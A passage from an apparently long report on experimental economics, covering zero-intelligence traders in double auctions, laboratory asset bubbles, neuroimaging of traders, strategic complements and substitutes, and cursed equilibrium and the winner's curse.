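The price changes clearly support the zero-intelligence model. The correlation between successive price changes was similar in every country, and Lin and colleagues ruled out the mechanical explanation that prices alternate just because some trades take place at a buyer's bid and others at a seller's higher ask. The correlation was still −0.41 among accepted bids alone and −0.45 among accepted asks alone. Dropping trades in which someone lost money also made little difference.

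The derivation of −0.5 assumes only that prices scatter independently around a steady level, so this correlation does not show that people trade at random. Traders who all knew the equilibrium price but made unrelated errors in their offers would produce the same correlation.

High-value and low-cost units tended to trade first, which seems to support the strategic theories. But some of this order arises automatically, because each trader had to trade their best unit before their second best. The correlation between a unit's place in the order of trades and its value was −0.54 for buyers, and the correlation with its cost was 0.52 for sellers. When Anufriev and colleagues gave each trader only one unit, the correlations were −0.06 and 0.21, too small to distinguish from zero in 23 rounds.

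The strategic theories did better in small markets. With six traders or fewer, the correlations for trading order were about 0.67 in absolute value, and the wrong units accounted for 31% of losses. With 36 traders or more, the figures were 0.42 and 53%. Traders can plausibly keep track of a few rivals but not of dozens, and each deal in a small market noticeably changes who is left. But the rule about trading one's best unit first also has more influence when there are few traders, so some of the difference in trading order may be mechanical. Successive price changes had nearly the same negative correlation in small and large markets, which neither strategic theory predicts.

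Other work suggests that strategic theory can describe small markets. Zheng, Martinelli and Wang, in *Competition with indivisibilities and few traders*, identify a condition under which a few traders are enough for a competitive result. In their experiments, Nash equilibrium was a good approximation to what happened, although the subjects had limited information.

### Learning from one period to the next

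Zero-intelligence traders start every period afresh, so models that use them cannot explain why repeated markets improve. David Easley and John Ledyard proposed a theory of this improvement in 1993. A buyer who saw prices between 90 and 130 in the last period has no reason to pay more than 130 in the next, and a seller has no reason to take less than 90. Each period's prices should therefore fall within the range of the previous period's.

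In the classroom data, 14.5% of trades fell outside that range, compared with 6.3% in the eight experiments that Easley and Ledyard analysed. But the range, which ran from about 23% below equilibrium to 46% above in the second period, shrank each period by about 9% of the equilibrium price. The range of zero-intelligence prices stayed constant. Lin and colleagues therefore suggest that zero intelligence describes trading within a period and that Easley and Ledyard's theory describes the adjustment between periods.

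Brewer and colleagues showed more directly that people contribute something that random traders lack. They designed a market in which the order of trades could not push prices towards equilibrium. Whenever a trader used up a value or a cost, the software immediately gave it to another trader, so supply and demand never shrank. The subjects did not know this. Prices still converged to the competitive equilibrium when people traded, but not when zero-intelligence robots did.

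Traders may not need much intelligence to reach the equilibrium price. According to *A single-item continuous double auction game* (2012), Dave Cliff and Janet Bruten found in 1997 that traders with a minimal ability to learn generally do so in repeated markets. Gjerstad and Dickhaut proposed somewhat more sophisticated traders, who use past offers to estimate the chance that a given price will be accepted and then choose the offer with the highest expected profit. These traders also settled at or near equilibrium in various simulated markets.

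Mathematical proof has come more slowly. *Social welfare and price discovery in double auction markets* (2026) proves that if repeated double auctions keep returning close to some set of prices and allocations, those prices and allocations form a competitive equilibrium, possibly after a redistribution of wealth. It does not prove that prices settle down, and it assumes that traders reveal their true values, whereas real buyers bid lower and real sellers ask for more.

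### Paid subjects

Most of the MobLab students played for no money, and some bought for more than a unit was worth to them or sold for less than it cost. Anufriev and colleagues analysed a version of the standard market with paid subjects, who earned $18 on average in groups of ten. Before each round, the experimenters shifted all the values and costs by the same random amount and dealt them out again, so that every round seemed like a new market. The table compares 24 rounds with simulations of zero-intelligence traders and of the researchers' own model:

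| | Paid subjects | Zero intelligence | New model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Efficiency | 70% | 40% | 68% |
| Trades (equilibrium is 13) | 7.7 | 3.5 | 6.8 |
| Average price (equilibrium is 112) | 106 | 109 | 107 |
| Correlation of successive price changes | −0.30 | −0.40 | −0.48 |
| Share of losses due to the wrong units trading | 6% | 0% | 2% |

The paid subjects were less efficient than the average MobLab class, mainly because they made too few trades. They had only 90 seconds, and some may have been satisfied after trading one or two units. Trading the wrong units caused hardly any of their lost efficiency, compared with nearly half in the classrooms. This difference counts against one of the main pieces of evidence for zero intelligence.

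Traders in the new model remember a set of possible offers and favour those that would earn an immediate profit. A buyer will not accept an ask higher than both of the last two prices, and a seller will not accept a bid lower than both. Traders with more to gain are likely to act sooner. Statistical tests rejected the zero-intelligence model but not this one. The researchers chose a memory of two trades partly because it fitted the data, but it also worked in their market with one unit per trader.

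The comparison is slightly unfair to zero-intelligence traders, because the researchers stopped each simulation after 40 offers, the average number that the subjects made. These random traders make many offers at prices nobody would accept, and would have found more trades with more offers. The result therefore shows that people need far fewer offers than random traders to find trades.

Some students in the classroom markets may have been placing orders at random. In *Individual evolutionary learning and zero-intelligence in the continuous double auction*, Arifovic, Donmez and colleagues (2022) tried to reproduce 2,090 MobLab observations with simulated traders. A mixture of 70% learning traders and 30% who placed random orders between 0 and 250 fitted the data very well, and better than zero-intelligence traders alone.

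### More repetitions and harder markets

Few classes played long enough to show how far learning would go. Only 469 of the 9,023 periods were the fourth or later. Lin and colleagues extrapolated that alpha would fall from 0.206 to 0.086 after 25 periods, with efficiency stable at about 92%. A paid experiment from 1984 that ran for 25 periods had an alpha approaching 0.059 and an efficiency of about 96%.

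*Competitive Market Behavior* (Ikica, Jantschgi and colleagues, 2023) provides newer, more controlled evidence from 104 double auctions with more than 1,700 subjects. Prices converged after a handful of periods. Early prices were typically below equilibrium, whereas in the MobLab data they were above it, and buyers initially bargained more aggressively than sellers. Whether prices approach equilibrium from above or below evidently varies between experiments and may depend on the design of the market. In the standard market, for example, prices would start at 100 and climb to 112 if the best remaining buyer and seller always split the surplus equally.

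Teachers also tend to choose markets that work well in class. Convergence is slower when equilibrium gives nearly all the surplus to one side, but the MobLab instructors did not use such designs. *An Investigation Report on Auction Mechanism Design* (2009) describes one of Smith's original experiments in which all sellers had the same cost, so the supply curve was flat. Prices became fairly stable, but above equilibrium, probably because sellers would have earned nothing at the equilibrium price and so had little reason to accept it.

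The trading rules also affect prices. *A classroom market experiment* analyses 243 markets in which students walked around the room and made deals in private, much as Chamberlin's subjects had. The equilibrium price was either £20 or £30. The average price was within £4 of it in about 70% of markets, but matched it to the nearest pound in only 5%. About 60% of markets had more trades than at equilibrium. For example, a buyer with a value of £40 might meet a seller with a cost of £30 and agree on £35, unaware that others were trading at £20. In the sessions the researchers examined most closely, about 30% of deals split the profit equally, and only about 17% were at the equilibrium price.

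## Bubbles in experimental asset markets

In the double auctions described so far, each subject was either a buyer or a seller, and buyers could not resell what they bought. In a stock market, anyone can buy a share in the hope of selling it for more. When experimenters allow resale, the rules that usually produce the right price for goods often produce a bubble, a period in which an asset trades well above its fundamental value. Economists can rarely be sure that a real boom was a bubble because they don't know the asset's fundamental value, whereas in an experiment the researcher sets it.

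### The 1988 market

Williams, Suchanek and Smith (1988), in *Bubbles, Crashes, and Endogenous Expectations in Experimental Spot Asset Markets*, introduced the design that most later experiments follow. *A Review of Research into Smith, Suchanek and Williams Markets* covers 33 published articles and 25 working papers on it. Nine or twelve traders start with some cash and some shares, and trade in a double auction for 15 periods, or 30 in some sessions. After each period, every share pays the same random dividend. In a common version, the dividend is equally likely to be 0, 8, 28 or 60 cents, which averages 24 cents. After the last dividend, the shares are worthless. The fundamental value in period *t* is therefore

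*V*(*t*) = $0.24 × (16 − *t*)

The asset's fundamental value was $3.60 in period 1, $1.92 in period 8 and $0.24 in period 15. The experimenters told traders this value before each period, so nobody had to calculate it.

Risk-averse traders should pay less than the fundamental value, because the dividends are uncertain. In the last period, a share is a gamble that pays 0, 8, 28 or 60 cents with equal probability. A trader with square-root utility who judges the gamble on its own gets an average utility of (√0 + √8 + √28 + √60)/4, or about 3.97, the same as from a certain payment of about 16 cents. This trader should sell the share for anything above that amount, although it pays 24 cents on average. If most traders are like this, prices should stay below the fundamental value throughout.

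Prices typically did begin below it. But they then climbed while the value fell, stayed high for several periods and crashed near the end. Williams and colleagues found bubbles followed by crashes in 14 of 22 experiments. Porter and Smith, in *Stock Market Bubbles in the Laboratory*, reviewed 72 markets and put typical peaks among first-time traders at two to three times the fundamental value. Bubbles shrank when the same people came back:

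| | First time | Second time | Third time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of markets | 19 | 4 | 3 |
| Swing in price relative to value (share of initial value) | 121% | 75% | 10% |
| Length of the boom in periods | 9.2 | 5.5 | 3.0 |
| Times the average share changed hands | 5.8 | 3.0 | 1.6 |

The last column is based on only three markets, but other researchers have also found that bubbles fade with repetition. However, what traders learn may not carry over to a different market. Akiyama, Hanaki and Ishikawa (2013), in *It is not just confusion! Strategic uncertainty in an experimental asset market*, cite an experiment in which bubbles returned when twice-experienced traders had more cash and faced more variable dividends.

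### What did not stop the bubbles

Risk aversion might have started the bubbles indirectly, if cautious traders with many shares sold some cheaply at the start and others mistook the subsequent recovery in prices for a trend. Porter and Smith report two tests of the role of risk. In one, all traders began with identical holdings, so nobody needed to sell shares to reduce their risk. In the other, every dividend was 24 cents. Neither change significantly reduced the bubbles.

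Letting traders sell borrowed shares, which they had to buy back later, did not shrink the bubbles. Letting them buy with borrowed money made bubbles larger among first-time traders, though this was tested in only two markets. A fee of 20 cents per trade made bubbles smaller but not shorter. Business people and stock dealers produced much the same bubbles as students.

Experimenters also tried adding three experts, graduate students who had read the 1988 paper, to markets of six or nine ordinary traders. The experts could sell borrowed shares and see how many bids and offers traders had made, which helps to predict price changes. When the other traders were new to the market, the experts had sold all they could by period 11 without stopping the bubble. They kept prices near the fundamental value only when the other traders had some experience.

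Ordinary traders were poor at predicting prices. Their average forecast missed every jump and turning point, and caught up one period later. The balance of bids and offers predicted prices better. When the two were equal, the price tended to fall by about 24 cents in the next period, as the asset's value did. When bids outnumbered offers, the price fell less or rose.

### Confusion or doubt about others

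A trader may overpay for a share because they are confused about what it is worth, or they may know what it is worth but expect to resell it to someone who will pay more. Williams and colleagues thought the bubbles in their experiments were caused by uncertainty about what others would do, which economists call strategic uncertainty.

In 2001, Vivian Lei, Charles Noussair and Charles Plott tested whether bubbles depend on buyers hoping to resell at a higher price. They banned resale, but some subjects still paid more than the expected dividends. The researchers suggested that subjects trade partly because they have nothing else to do in an experiment. Michael Kirchler and colleagues found in 2012 that mispricing was much smaller when the instructions described the shares as stock in a gold mine that was running out. Many subjects had presumably assumed that a share keeps its value.

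An experiment by Stephen Cheung and colleagues suggests that traders' doubts about whether others understand the asset's value also contribute to mispricing. They trained traders thoroughly in how the value falls. Prices were much closer to the value when traders knew that everyone had received this training. When trained traders thought that some others might not have been trained, mispricing was as large as without any training.

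Akiyama and colleagues measured both causes in one experiment. Their asset paid exactly 12 units of experimental money in each of ten periods, so its fundamental value fell from 120 to 12, and subjects had a table of these values. Of the 173 subjects, 72 traded in groups of six people. The other 101 were told that they were trading with five computers, which would always bid and ask exactly the fundamental value. Before trading began, everyone forecast the price in all ten periods.

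Subjects who faced computers had no reason to be unsure about the other traders, so any error in their forecasts must have come from confusion. Subjects who faced people could be wrong for either reason. The table shows the median subject's average error as a percentage of the average fundamental value:

| | Error with computers | Error with people | Share due to confusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| All subjects | 31.5% | 58.3% | 54% |
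| Subjects with a perfect reasoning score | 18.3% | 57.0% | 32% |

The reasoning test had three questions with tempting wrong answers. For example, if a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together and the bat costs $1.00 more than the ball, the ball costs 5 cents, not 10. The forecasts of subjects who got at most one question right did not differ significantly between the two kinds of market, so confusion probably caused most of their error. Subjects with perfect scores, when they faced people, made forecasts about as far from the fundamental value as low scorers did, but apparently because they expected others to misprice the asset.

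The even split between the two causes applies to forecasts made before anyone had seen a price, and it may change once people trade. It also depends on how the researchers described the computers. In an earlier experiment, they told subjects only that the computers maximised profit without making mistakes, and the forecasts did not differ significantly from those in all-human markets, evidently because subjects found it hard to work out what rational traders would do.

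The shape of the price path is not enough to identify which cause produced a bubble, because simulated traders with no beliefs can reproduce it. In *Asset Price Bubbles and Crashes with Near-Zero-Intelligence Traders*, Duffy and Ünver (2003) programmed traders whose offers are a weighted average of the last period's price and a random number between zero and a fixed multiple of the fundamental value. If the multiple is four, the last price has a weight of 80%, and trades take place at the average offer, prices start low, at $1.44, because there is no earlier price to follow. They rise above the fundamental value in period 3 and peak at $4.23 in period 7, when the value is $2.16. They then decline because the random numbers shrink with the value.

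### The bubble game

Moinas and Pouget (2009), in *Rational and Irrational Bubbles*, designed a game simple enough to distinguish traders who make mistakes from those who bet on the mistakes of others. Three traders, in random order, are offered an asset that they all know is worthless. The first price is a power of ten, and each later price is ten times the one before. A buyer can resell only if the next trader agrees to buy, and the last trader cannot resell.

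Each trader risks only 1 euro of their own. An outside financier pays the rest of the price and takes a proportional share of the proceeds. A trader who buys at 100 therefore owns one hundredth of the asset. If the next trader pays 1,000, the first gets back 10 and gains 9. If the next trader refuses, the first loses 1. The gain and loss are the same at every price, so with a probability *p* of reselling, buying earns

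9*p* − (1 − *p*) = 10*p* − 1

on average. It is worth buying whenever the chance of reselling is above one in ten.

Buying can be rational if prices have no upper limit. The first price is 1 with probability 1/2, 10 with probability 1/4, 100 with probability 1/8, and so on. A trader who is offered the asset at 100 could be first, second or third, and is last with probability 4/7. If the others always buy, this trader can resell with probability 3/7 and earns about 3.3 on average. The chance of being last is at most 4/7 at every price, so it is an equilibrium for everyone to buy, though it is also one for everyone to refuse.

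A cap on the first price removes the equilibrium in which everyone buys. If the first price can only be 1, the three prices are 1, 10 and 100, and backward induction applies:

- The trader offered 100 must be last, and refuses.
- The trader offered 10 foresees this refusal, and refuses too.
- The trader offered 1 foresees both refusals, and also refuses.

With a cap of 10,000 on the first price, the highest possible price is 1,000,000. The same argument then takes six steps to reach a trader who is offered the asset at 1.

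Bubbles were about as likely with a cap as without one. People bought more often when they were further from the highest price, and less often when they were more likely to be last or were more risk-averse. Moinas and Pouget explained this with the cognitive hierarchy and quantal response models. For a cap of 1, the models predict these rates of buying:

| Price offered | Nash equilibrium | Cognitive hierarchy, *τ* = 0.67 | Quantal response, *λ* = 1 |
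|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0% | 26% | 27% |
| 10 | 0% | 74% | 84% |
| 1 | 0% | 74% | Over 99% |

Moinas and Pouget estimated *τ* in the cognitive hierarchy model at 0.67, which puts 51% of players at level 0. Half of these mistakenly buy at 100 by chance, so a more sophisticated trader who is offered 10 has at least a 26% chance of reselling, well above the 10% needed. In quantal response equilibrium, for which they estimated *λ* at 2.54, a trader offered 100 also sometimes buys by mistake, and this makes buying at 10 profitable. Both models fitted much better than Nash equilibrium.

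In *Learning in Speculative Bubbles*, Hong, Moinas and Pouget (2018) had 132 students play the game 10 or 20 times with changing partners. With a cap of 1, the share of markets without a bubble rose from 30% in the first round to 80% in the tenth. With a cap of 10,000, large bubbles were still very common after 20 rounds, although only 18 students played that version 20 times. Traders who buy at low prices often manage to resell, and the profit from one resale covers the losses from nine failures, so they can learn from experience to keep buying.

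### Brain activity during bubbles

Camerer worked on two brain-imaging studies of who buys into a bubble and who gets out in time. In the first, *In the Mind of the Market* (2013), De Martino, O'Doherty and colleagues scanned 21 people while they traded in recordings of six markets of the 1988 type, three of which had bubbles. The subjects saw bids and asks arrive and could buy or sell at the current price, but could not influence it.

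De Martino and colleagues focused on two neighbouring areas at the front of the brain, one involved in judging value and the other in thinking about what others intend. Activity in the value area followed the worth of a subject's holdings more closely in the bubble markets. This effect was stronger in subjects who paid further above the fundamental value, and these subjects earned less. Activity in the two areas was also more closely linked during bubbles. The researchers concluded that guessing at other traders' intentions inflates the value people place on their holdings.

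The evidence for this is thin. Fourteen of the subjects took a test of reading emotions from photographs of eyes, and their scores had a correlation of 0.57 with activity in the intentions area during bubbles. With so few people, the true correlation could be anything from about 0.06 to 0.85. The correlation in markets without bubbles was 0.32, and the difference could easily be chance.

In the later study, *Irrational exuberance and neural crash warning signals during endogenous experimental market bubbles*, Smith, Lohrenz and colleagues (2014) ran 16 live markets with 11 to 23 traders each. They scanned the brains of two or three traders in each market, 44 in all. (The first author is Alec Smith, not Vernon Smith.) A share paid an average dividend of 0.70 per period for 50 periods, and the experimenters then bought it back for 14. Cash earned 5% interest, so 14 in cash also earned 0.70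 per period, and the fundamental value stayed at 14 throughout.

The median peak price was 64.30, and prices fell back to about 14 by the end. The shares' value did not fall, so confusion about a falling value cannot explain these bubbles. The growing supply of cash may have contributed. At 5% interest, each trader's initial 100 units would grow to about 1,150 over 50 periods, while the number of shares stayed the same.

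Average activity in the nucleus accumbens, a brain area that responds to rewards, rose and fell with the bubble. The price more than halved within five periods 11.7% of the time when this activity was high and 2.6% of the time when it was low. Activity was similar in the highest and lowest earners, but traders who were more inclined to buy after high activity earned less, with a correlation of −0.52.

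High earners began to sell several periods before the peak. At about the same time, high earners, but not low earners, showed rising activity in the anterior insula, an area associated with risk and bodily discomfort. Traders whose selling more closely followed their insula activity tended to earn more (correlation 0.46). Smith and colleagues suggest that this activity may be an early warning.

Each earnings group contained only about 15 scanned people, and the researchers lined up the markets by their peaks, which a trader cannot identify until later. Activity in the nucleus accumbens also follows the price, so a high price alone might predict crashes as well. Since many things besides danger activate the insula, these correlations cannot show that discomfort caused the selling. An intervention is better evidence of cause, and *Stimulating the Dorsolateral Prefrontal Cortex Decreases the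 Asset Bubble* reports one that applied a weak electric current to a different part of the brain.

### One price or many

Trading rules may be easier to change than traders' behaviour. *Trading Institutions in Experimental Asset Markets* (Guler, Lugovskyy and colleagues, 2024) compared three sets of rules in 15 markets with 132 traders. Five markets each used a double auction, a call market or tâtonnement. In a call market, traders submit orders in secret and all trades in a period take place at a single price. In tâtonnement, a computer announces a price, traders state how much they would buy or sell, and the computer adjusts the price until supply roughly equals demand.

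| Median market | Double auction | Call market | Tâtonnement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average gap between price and value | 82% | 35% | 28% |
| Shares traded per period | 27% | 8% | 11% |

Guler and colleagues explain the difference with a model in which some traders value a share at slightly more than its last price. In a call market this bias raises the price once per period, but in a double auction it can do so after every trade. If each of ten trades raised the price by 2%, the total rise would be 22%.

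Traders who did well on the same reasoning test that Akiyama and colleagues used earned more than the others in double auctions, but not under the other rules. A single price may therefore protect less sophisticated traders. The estimates are rough because there were only five markets of each kind. The price gap did not differ significantly between double auctions and call markets, but it did between double auctions and the two single-price designs pooled together.

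### When expectations move the price

Bubbles can also form without a double auction or a falling value. Bao, Hommes and Makarewicz (2017), in *Bubble formation and (in)efficient markets in learning-to-forecast and optimise experiments*, put subjects in groups of six for 50 rounds. The asset paid 3.3 per round and the interest rate was 5%, so its fundamental value was always 3.3/0.05 = 66. Some groups only forecast the next price, and a computer traded for them. Apart from small random shocks, the price was

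66 + (20/21) × (average forecast − 66)

If the average forecast is 87, the price is 86. Forecasters who are 21 above the fundamental value therefore miss the price by only 1, and have little reason to change their forecasts. Economists say such a market has positive feedback, because higher expectations raise the price. With negative feedback, higher expectations lower the price, as when farmers who expect a high price grow more and so push it down. Bao and colleagues point out that prices in experimental markets with negative feedback converge quickly to the fundamental value.

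None of the markets with positive feedback converged reliably. Prices were most stable in the groups that only forecast prices, and deviated further from the fundamental value when subjects chose how much to buy or sell. In some groups that did both, prices repeatedly rose and crashed, with peaks at more than three times the fundamental value. Most subjects in these groups also did not trade the best amount given their own forecasts, so better forecasts would have removed only some of their mistakes.

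## Building behaviour into models of price

The contrast between positive and negative feedback suggests that the effect of people's mistakes on a price depends on how everyone else responds to them. In *When Does "Economic Man" Dominate Social Behavior?*, Camerer and Fehr (2006) had already proposed that, generally, a few rational people can cancel the errors of the rest when people gain by doing the opposite of what others do, but that a few irrational people can move the whole market when people gain by copying others, because the rational ones imitate them.

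Economists call these two cases strategic substitutes and strategic complements. Decisions to enter a market with limited room are substitutes, since each extra entrant makes entry less attractive to everyone else. Decisions to buy into a bubble are complements as long as someone else is likely to buy later at a higher price.

### When errors cancel and when they spread

Suppose many sellers have been charging $20 when conditions change and the equilibrium price falls to $10. A quarter of the sellers keep charging $20 out of habit. The rest correctly predict the average price and charge whatever is most profitable, which is

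10 + *s* × (average price − 10)

With complements *s* is positive, so a seller should charge more when others do. With substitutes it is negative.

| | What the rational sellers charge | Average price |
|---|---|---|
| Complements (*s* = 0.8) | $15.00 | $16.25 |
| No interaction (*s* = 0) | $10.00 | $12.50 |
| Substitutes (*s* = −0.8) | $8.75 | $11.56 |

With complements, the rational sellers cut their prices only halfway to the new equilibrium, because cutting further would lose them money while the others charge $20. The average price therefore falls by less than 40% of the required amount, even though three quarters of the sellers fully understand the situation. With substitutes, the rational sellers cut their prices below the new equilibrium, which offsets much of the others' inertia.

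Camerer and Fehr apply the same rule to generosity. A selfish minority can destroy cooperation in a group if the others respond by giving less, and a fair-minded minority can sustain it by giving selfish people a reason to cooperate.

### Sticky prices in the laboratory

Fehr and Tyran (2007), in *Limited Rationality and Strategic Interaction*, tested the rule with a game lasting many periods. In each period, every subject chose a price and forecast the average price of the others. Halfway through, the experimenters announced a cut in the money supply. In the new equilibrium, all prices were lower but everyone's real earnings were the same, and subjects could change their prices at once.

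In one treatment, a subject's best price rose with the average price of the others, and in the second treatment it fell at the same rate. The researchers kept everything else as similar as they could, including the equilibrium prices, the real earnings and the cost of a given mistake. They had first tried a more realistic market in which each firm sold a slightly different product, but subjects could earn more by colluding to keep prices high, and their attempts slowed the adjustment. In the final design, nobody could gain from collusion.

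After the announcement, prices were immediately statistically indistinguishable from the new equilibrium with substitutes, but measurably different from it for eight periods with complements. Fehr and Tyran give two reasons why some subjects were slow to cut their prices. One is money illusion, which here means treating a larger number of currency units as a larger real income. The other is anchoring, which means adjusting too little from a familiar starting point, in this case the old price.

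The treatments also affected whether subjects had rational expectations. After the shock, 49% did with substitutes but only 26% did with complements. The example above suggests why. A seller who expects the average price to stay at $20 is wrong by $3.75 with complements and by $8.44 with substitutes. The larger error is easier to notice and costs the seller more, so the seller has more reason to reconsider that expectation.

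*The Effects of Focal Points and the Strategic Environment on Nominal Price* (2018) argues that this difference comes partly from the strategic setting and partly from the payoff tables subjects used, in which certain numbers stood out differently in the two treatments. Changing these focal points reduced the difference in initial adjustment by 59%. The rest seems to arise because subjects thought fewer prices were worth considering when prices were substitutes.

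Other experiments confirm that prices can be slow to adjust, for various reasons. *Nominal Price Shocks in Monopolistically Competitive Markets* reports much longer delays than standard models of costly price changes and outdated information predict, partly because many sellers did not choose the best price even given their own forecasts. In an asset market studied by Noussair, Richter and Tyran, prices rose quickly after an inflationary shock but fell slowly and incompletely after a deflationary one. The rule about substitutes and complements does not address this asymmetry, but reluctance to accept a loss in money terms might explain it.

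### Fair people and lopsided prices

Offers in ultimatum games are far from what selfish behaviour would predict, while prices in most markets for goods are close to it. People may act more selfishly in markets than in private. Roth, Prasnikar and colleagues (1991) compared the two settings directly in *Bargaining and Market Behavior in Jerusalem, Ljubljana, Pittsburgh, and Tokyo*. Their bargaining experiment was an ultimatum game. In their market experiment, several buyers each made an offer to one seller, who could accept or refuse the highest. In equilibrium, competition among the buyers gives the seller almost the whole surplus.

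Market outcomes converged to this lopsided equilibrium in all four countries, while bargaining outcomes differed between countries and didn't reach equilibrium in any of them. The market also served as a check on the experiment, because if the differences in bargaining had come from the translations, the currencies or the people running the sessions, they should have shown up in the market too.

Fehr and Schmidt showed that inequality aversion can account for both results with the same preferences. Their formula for larger groups averages a player's envy and guilt over all the other players. Suppose nine buyers compete for a surplus of $10, envy and guilt each have a weight of 1/2, and the best offer so far is $6. A buyer who lets it stand earns nothing, while the seller gets $6 and the winning buyer $4. The loser is behind by $10 in total, or $1.11 per other player, for a utility of about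 −0.56. If this buyer offered $6.10 instead, they would keep $3.90. Envy of the seller and guilt towards the eight losing buyers would reduce the buyer's utility by about 1.86, to about 2.04.

The same is true at any offer below $10, so the buyers bid each other up until almost nothing is left. Unlike a responder in an ultimatum game, a buyer in the market can't remove the inequality by refusing, because someone else will trade with the seller anyway and the loser will still be $10 behind in total. Competition makes fairness irrelevant to the price here, so a researcher who saw only the market would wrongly infer that the buyers were selfish.

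Larry Samuelson (2004), in *Economic Theory and Experimental Economics*, warns that explanations based on fairness are easy to stretch to fit new results. He describes an experiment by Prasnikar and Roth in which subjects settled on very unequal outcomes that left nobody worse off than the more equal ones. Fairness could be defined to allow that kind of inequality, but if its definition changes with every new result, researchers cannot use it to predict the next one. Samuelson values Fehr and Schmidt's model because it makes clear predictions in new situations, even though researchers have found cases where it fails.

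### A buyer who neglects what acceptance reveals

In the company-buying problem from the start of this report, the firm's value to its owner is spread evenly from $0 to $100, and it is worth 50% more to the buyer. People bid even though every positive bid loses money on average, and fairness has little to do with it.

*Cursed Equilibrium* (Eyster and Rabin, 2005) models this mistake with one added parameter, *χ* (chi), which runs from 0 to 1. Players correctly predict how often others will take each action, but underestimate how much those actions depend on private information. In this case, the buyer knows that a bid of *b* will succeed *b*% of the time, but assigns probability *χ* to acceptance being unrelated to the firm's value, and 1 − *χ* to the true relationship.

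If acceptance revealed nothing, the average firm would be worth $50 to its owner and $75 to the buyer. In truth, the firms that accept are worth an average of *b*/2 to their owners and 0.75*b* to the buyer. The buyer therefore expects an average profit of

(*b*/100) × [75*χ* + 0.75(1 − *χ*)*b* − *b*] = (*b*/100) × [75*χ* − (0.25 + 0.75*χ*)*b*]

This is largest when

*b* = 37.5*χ* / (0.25 + 0.75*χ*)

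The real average result is a loss of *b*²/400, because the bid succeeds with probability *b*/100 and each purchase loses *b*/4 on average.

| *χ* | Bid | Profit the buyer expects | Actual average loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $0 | $0 | $0 |
| 1/4 | $21.43 | $2.01 | $1.15 |
| 1/2 | $30.00 | $5.63 | $2.25 |
| 1 | $37.50 | $14.06 | $3.52 |

Even slight neglect has a large effect on bids. A buyer with *χ* = 1/4 is three quarters of the way to understanding the problem, but bids more than half as much as one who doesn't understand it at all.

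Real bids are higher still, typically above $50, but the model cannot produce one above $37.50, so something else must be raising them. *The Origin of the Winner's Curse* (2009) turned the problem into a choice for one person, with no other player to misjudge. People still overbid, which suggests that many have trouble thinking through what would be true if their bid succeeded, regardless of what they believe about sellers. Martínez-Marquina and colleagues' finding that hypothetical events are hard to reason about is consistent with this.

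The parameter does better at predicting the direction of mistakes. If the owner's possible values lie in a narrow range well above zero, a buyer should bid high enough to get every firm. A buyer who neglects what acceptance reveals will bid too low, because they do not realise that a higher bid attracts better firms. Charles Holt and Roger Sherman tested three ranges in 1994, with the firm again worth half as much again to the buyer:

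| Owner's possible values | Rational bid | Bid when *χ* = 1 | Subjects' average bid |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 3 | 2.00 | 2.00 | 2.03 |
| 1.5 to 6 | 3.00 | 3.56 | 3.78 |
| 0.5 to 1 | 1.00 | 0.81 | 0.74 |

Subjects bid too much, too little or almost exactly the right amount where the model predicts they will. A taste for winning could explain the result in the second row but not the third. In the last two rows, though, subjects again went slightly beyond what even complete neglect would produce.

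### The winner's curse

The best-known consequence of this neglect is the winner's curse, which affects auctions for goods that are worth the same to everyone but whose value nobody knows for certain, such as drilling rights. The bidder with the most optimistic estimate tends to win, and that estimate is usually too high. Rational bidders allow for this by bidding well below their estimates.

In an experiment by Max Bazerman and William Samuelson, students bid for jars of coins that each held $8. Their guesses of a jar's value averaged only $5.13, but the average winning bid was $10.01.

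A simpler auction by Christopher Avery and John Kagel allows a more exact comparison. Two bidders each receive a private number between 1 and 4, and the prize is worth the sum of the two numbers. The higher bidder wins and pays the lower bid. In equilibrium, a bidder with the number *x* bids 2*x*, because a small change in the bid matters only when the other bidder has nearly the same number. A bidder who ignores what winning reveals just adds the average of the other number, and bids *x* + 2.5. The line that best fitted inexperienced subjects' bids was

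bid = 2.95 + 1.00*x*

The slope is half the rational slope, as expected under complete neglect. Subjects with low numbers overbid, while those with high numbers underbid. The intercept is higher than neglect can explain, and some subjects bid more than the prize could be worth given their own number.

Eyster and Rabin's model also predicts that, under assumptions most of the experiments satisfy, bidders as a group will lose money only if there are at least four of them. With enough bidders, any *χ* above zero leads to losses. Kagel and Dan Levin's survey of the experiments had found the winner's curse only in auctions with five or more bidders. In private-value auctions the model predicts the same bids as standard theory, since rivals' information does not affect what the good is worth to a bidder. It therefore cannot explain the overbidding that researchers have attributed to risk aversion.

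Crawford and Iriberri (2007), in *Level-k Auctions*, offer a rival explanation based on limited reasoning. A level-1 bidder believes that the others bid at random, so expects to learn nothing about the prize's value from winning, and therefore behaves as if *χ* were 1.

### Bets that nobody should accept

If people ignore what a willing seller knows, they may also bet against someone who is better informed. Suppose a ball is equally likely to be red, white or blue. Ann learns only whether it is red, and Ben learns only whether it is blue. They can agree to a bet with these terms:

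- If the ball is red, Ann pays Ben $10.
- If it is white, Ann pays Ben $2.
- If it is blue, Ben pays Ann $10.

Ann refuses if the ball is red. Otherwise it is white or blue, and the bet looks attractive because she has an equal chance of losing $2 or winning $10. But Ben will refuse if the ball is blue, so Ann can only lose. A rational Ann therefore always refuses, and they never bet. This is an instance of a theorem Paul Milgrom and Nancy Stokey published in 1982, which implies that private information alone should not lead rational people to bet against each other or speculate in shares.

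When the ball is not red, Ben accepts half the time, always when it is white and never when it is blue. If Ann gives weight *χ* to the idea that his acceptance is unrelated to the colour, the bet seems to her to be worth 3*χ* − 1 dollars on average. She therefore accepts when *χ* is above 1/3, and loses $2 whenever the bet takes place.

The cognitive hierarchy model gives almost the same condition. If Ann believes that a share *q* of people in Ben's position accept at random, the bet seems worth 3*q* − 1. With an average of 1.5 thinking steps, level-1 players put this share at 100%, level-2 players at 40% and level-3 players at 28%, so levels 1 and 2 accept and higher levels refuse. If half of the level-0 players also accept, about 70% of people in Ann's position should take the bet.

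Eyster and Rabin knew of no experimental evidence on trades quite like this one, but Doron Sonsino, Ido Erev and Sharon Gilat studied similar bets around the same time and found that many subjects accepted them. People could also bet out of overconfidence, because they think their own information is better than it is. But overconfidence cannot explain why people overbid for the firm, because the buyer there has no private information to be overconfident about.

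### Loss aversion and lottery-like shares

Adding prospect theory to a model affects prices even when nobody misjudges anybody else, because it changes how much risk people will accept at a given price.

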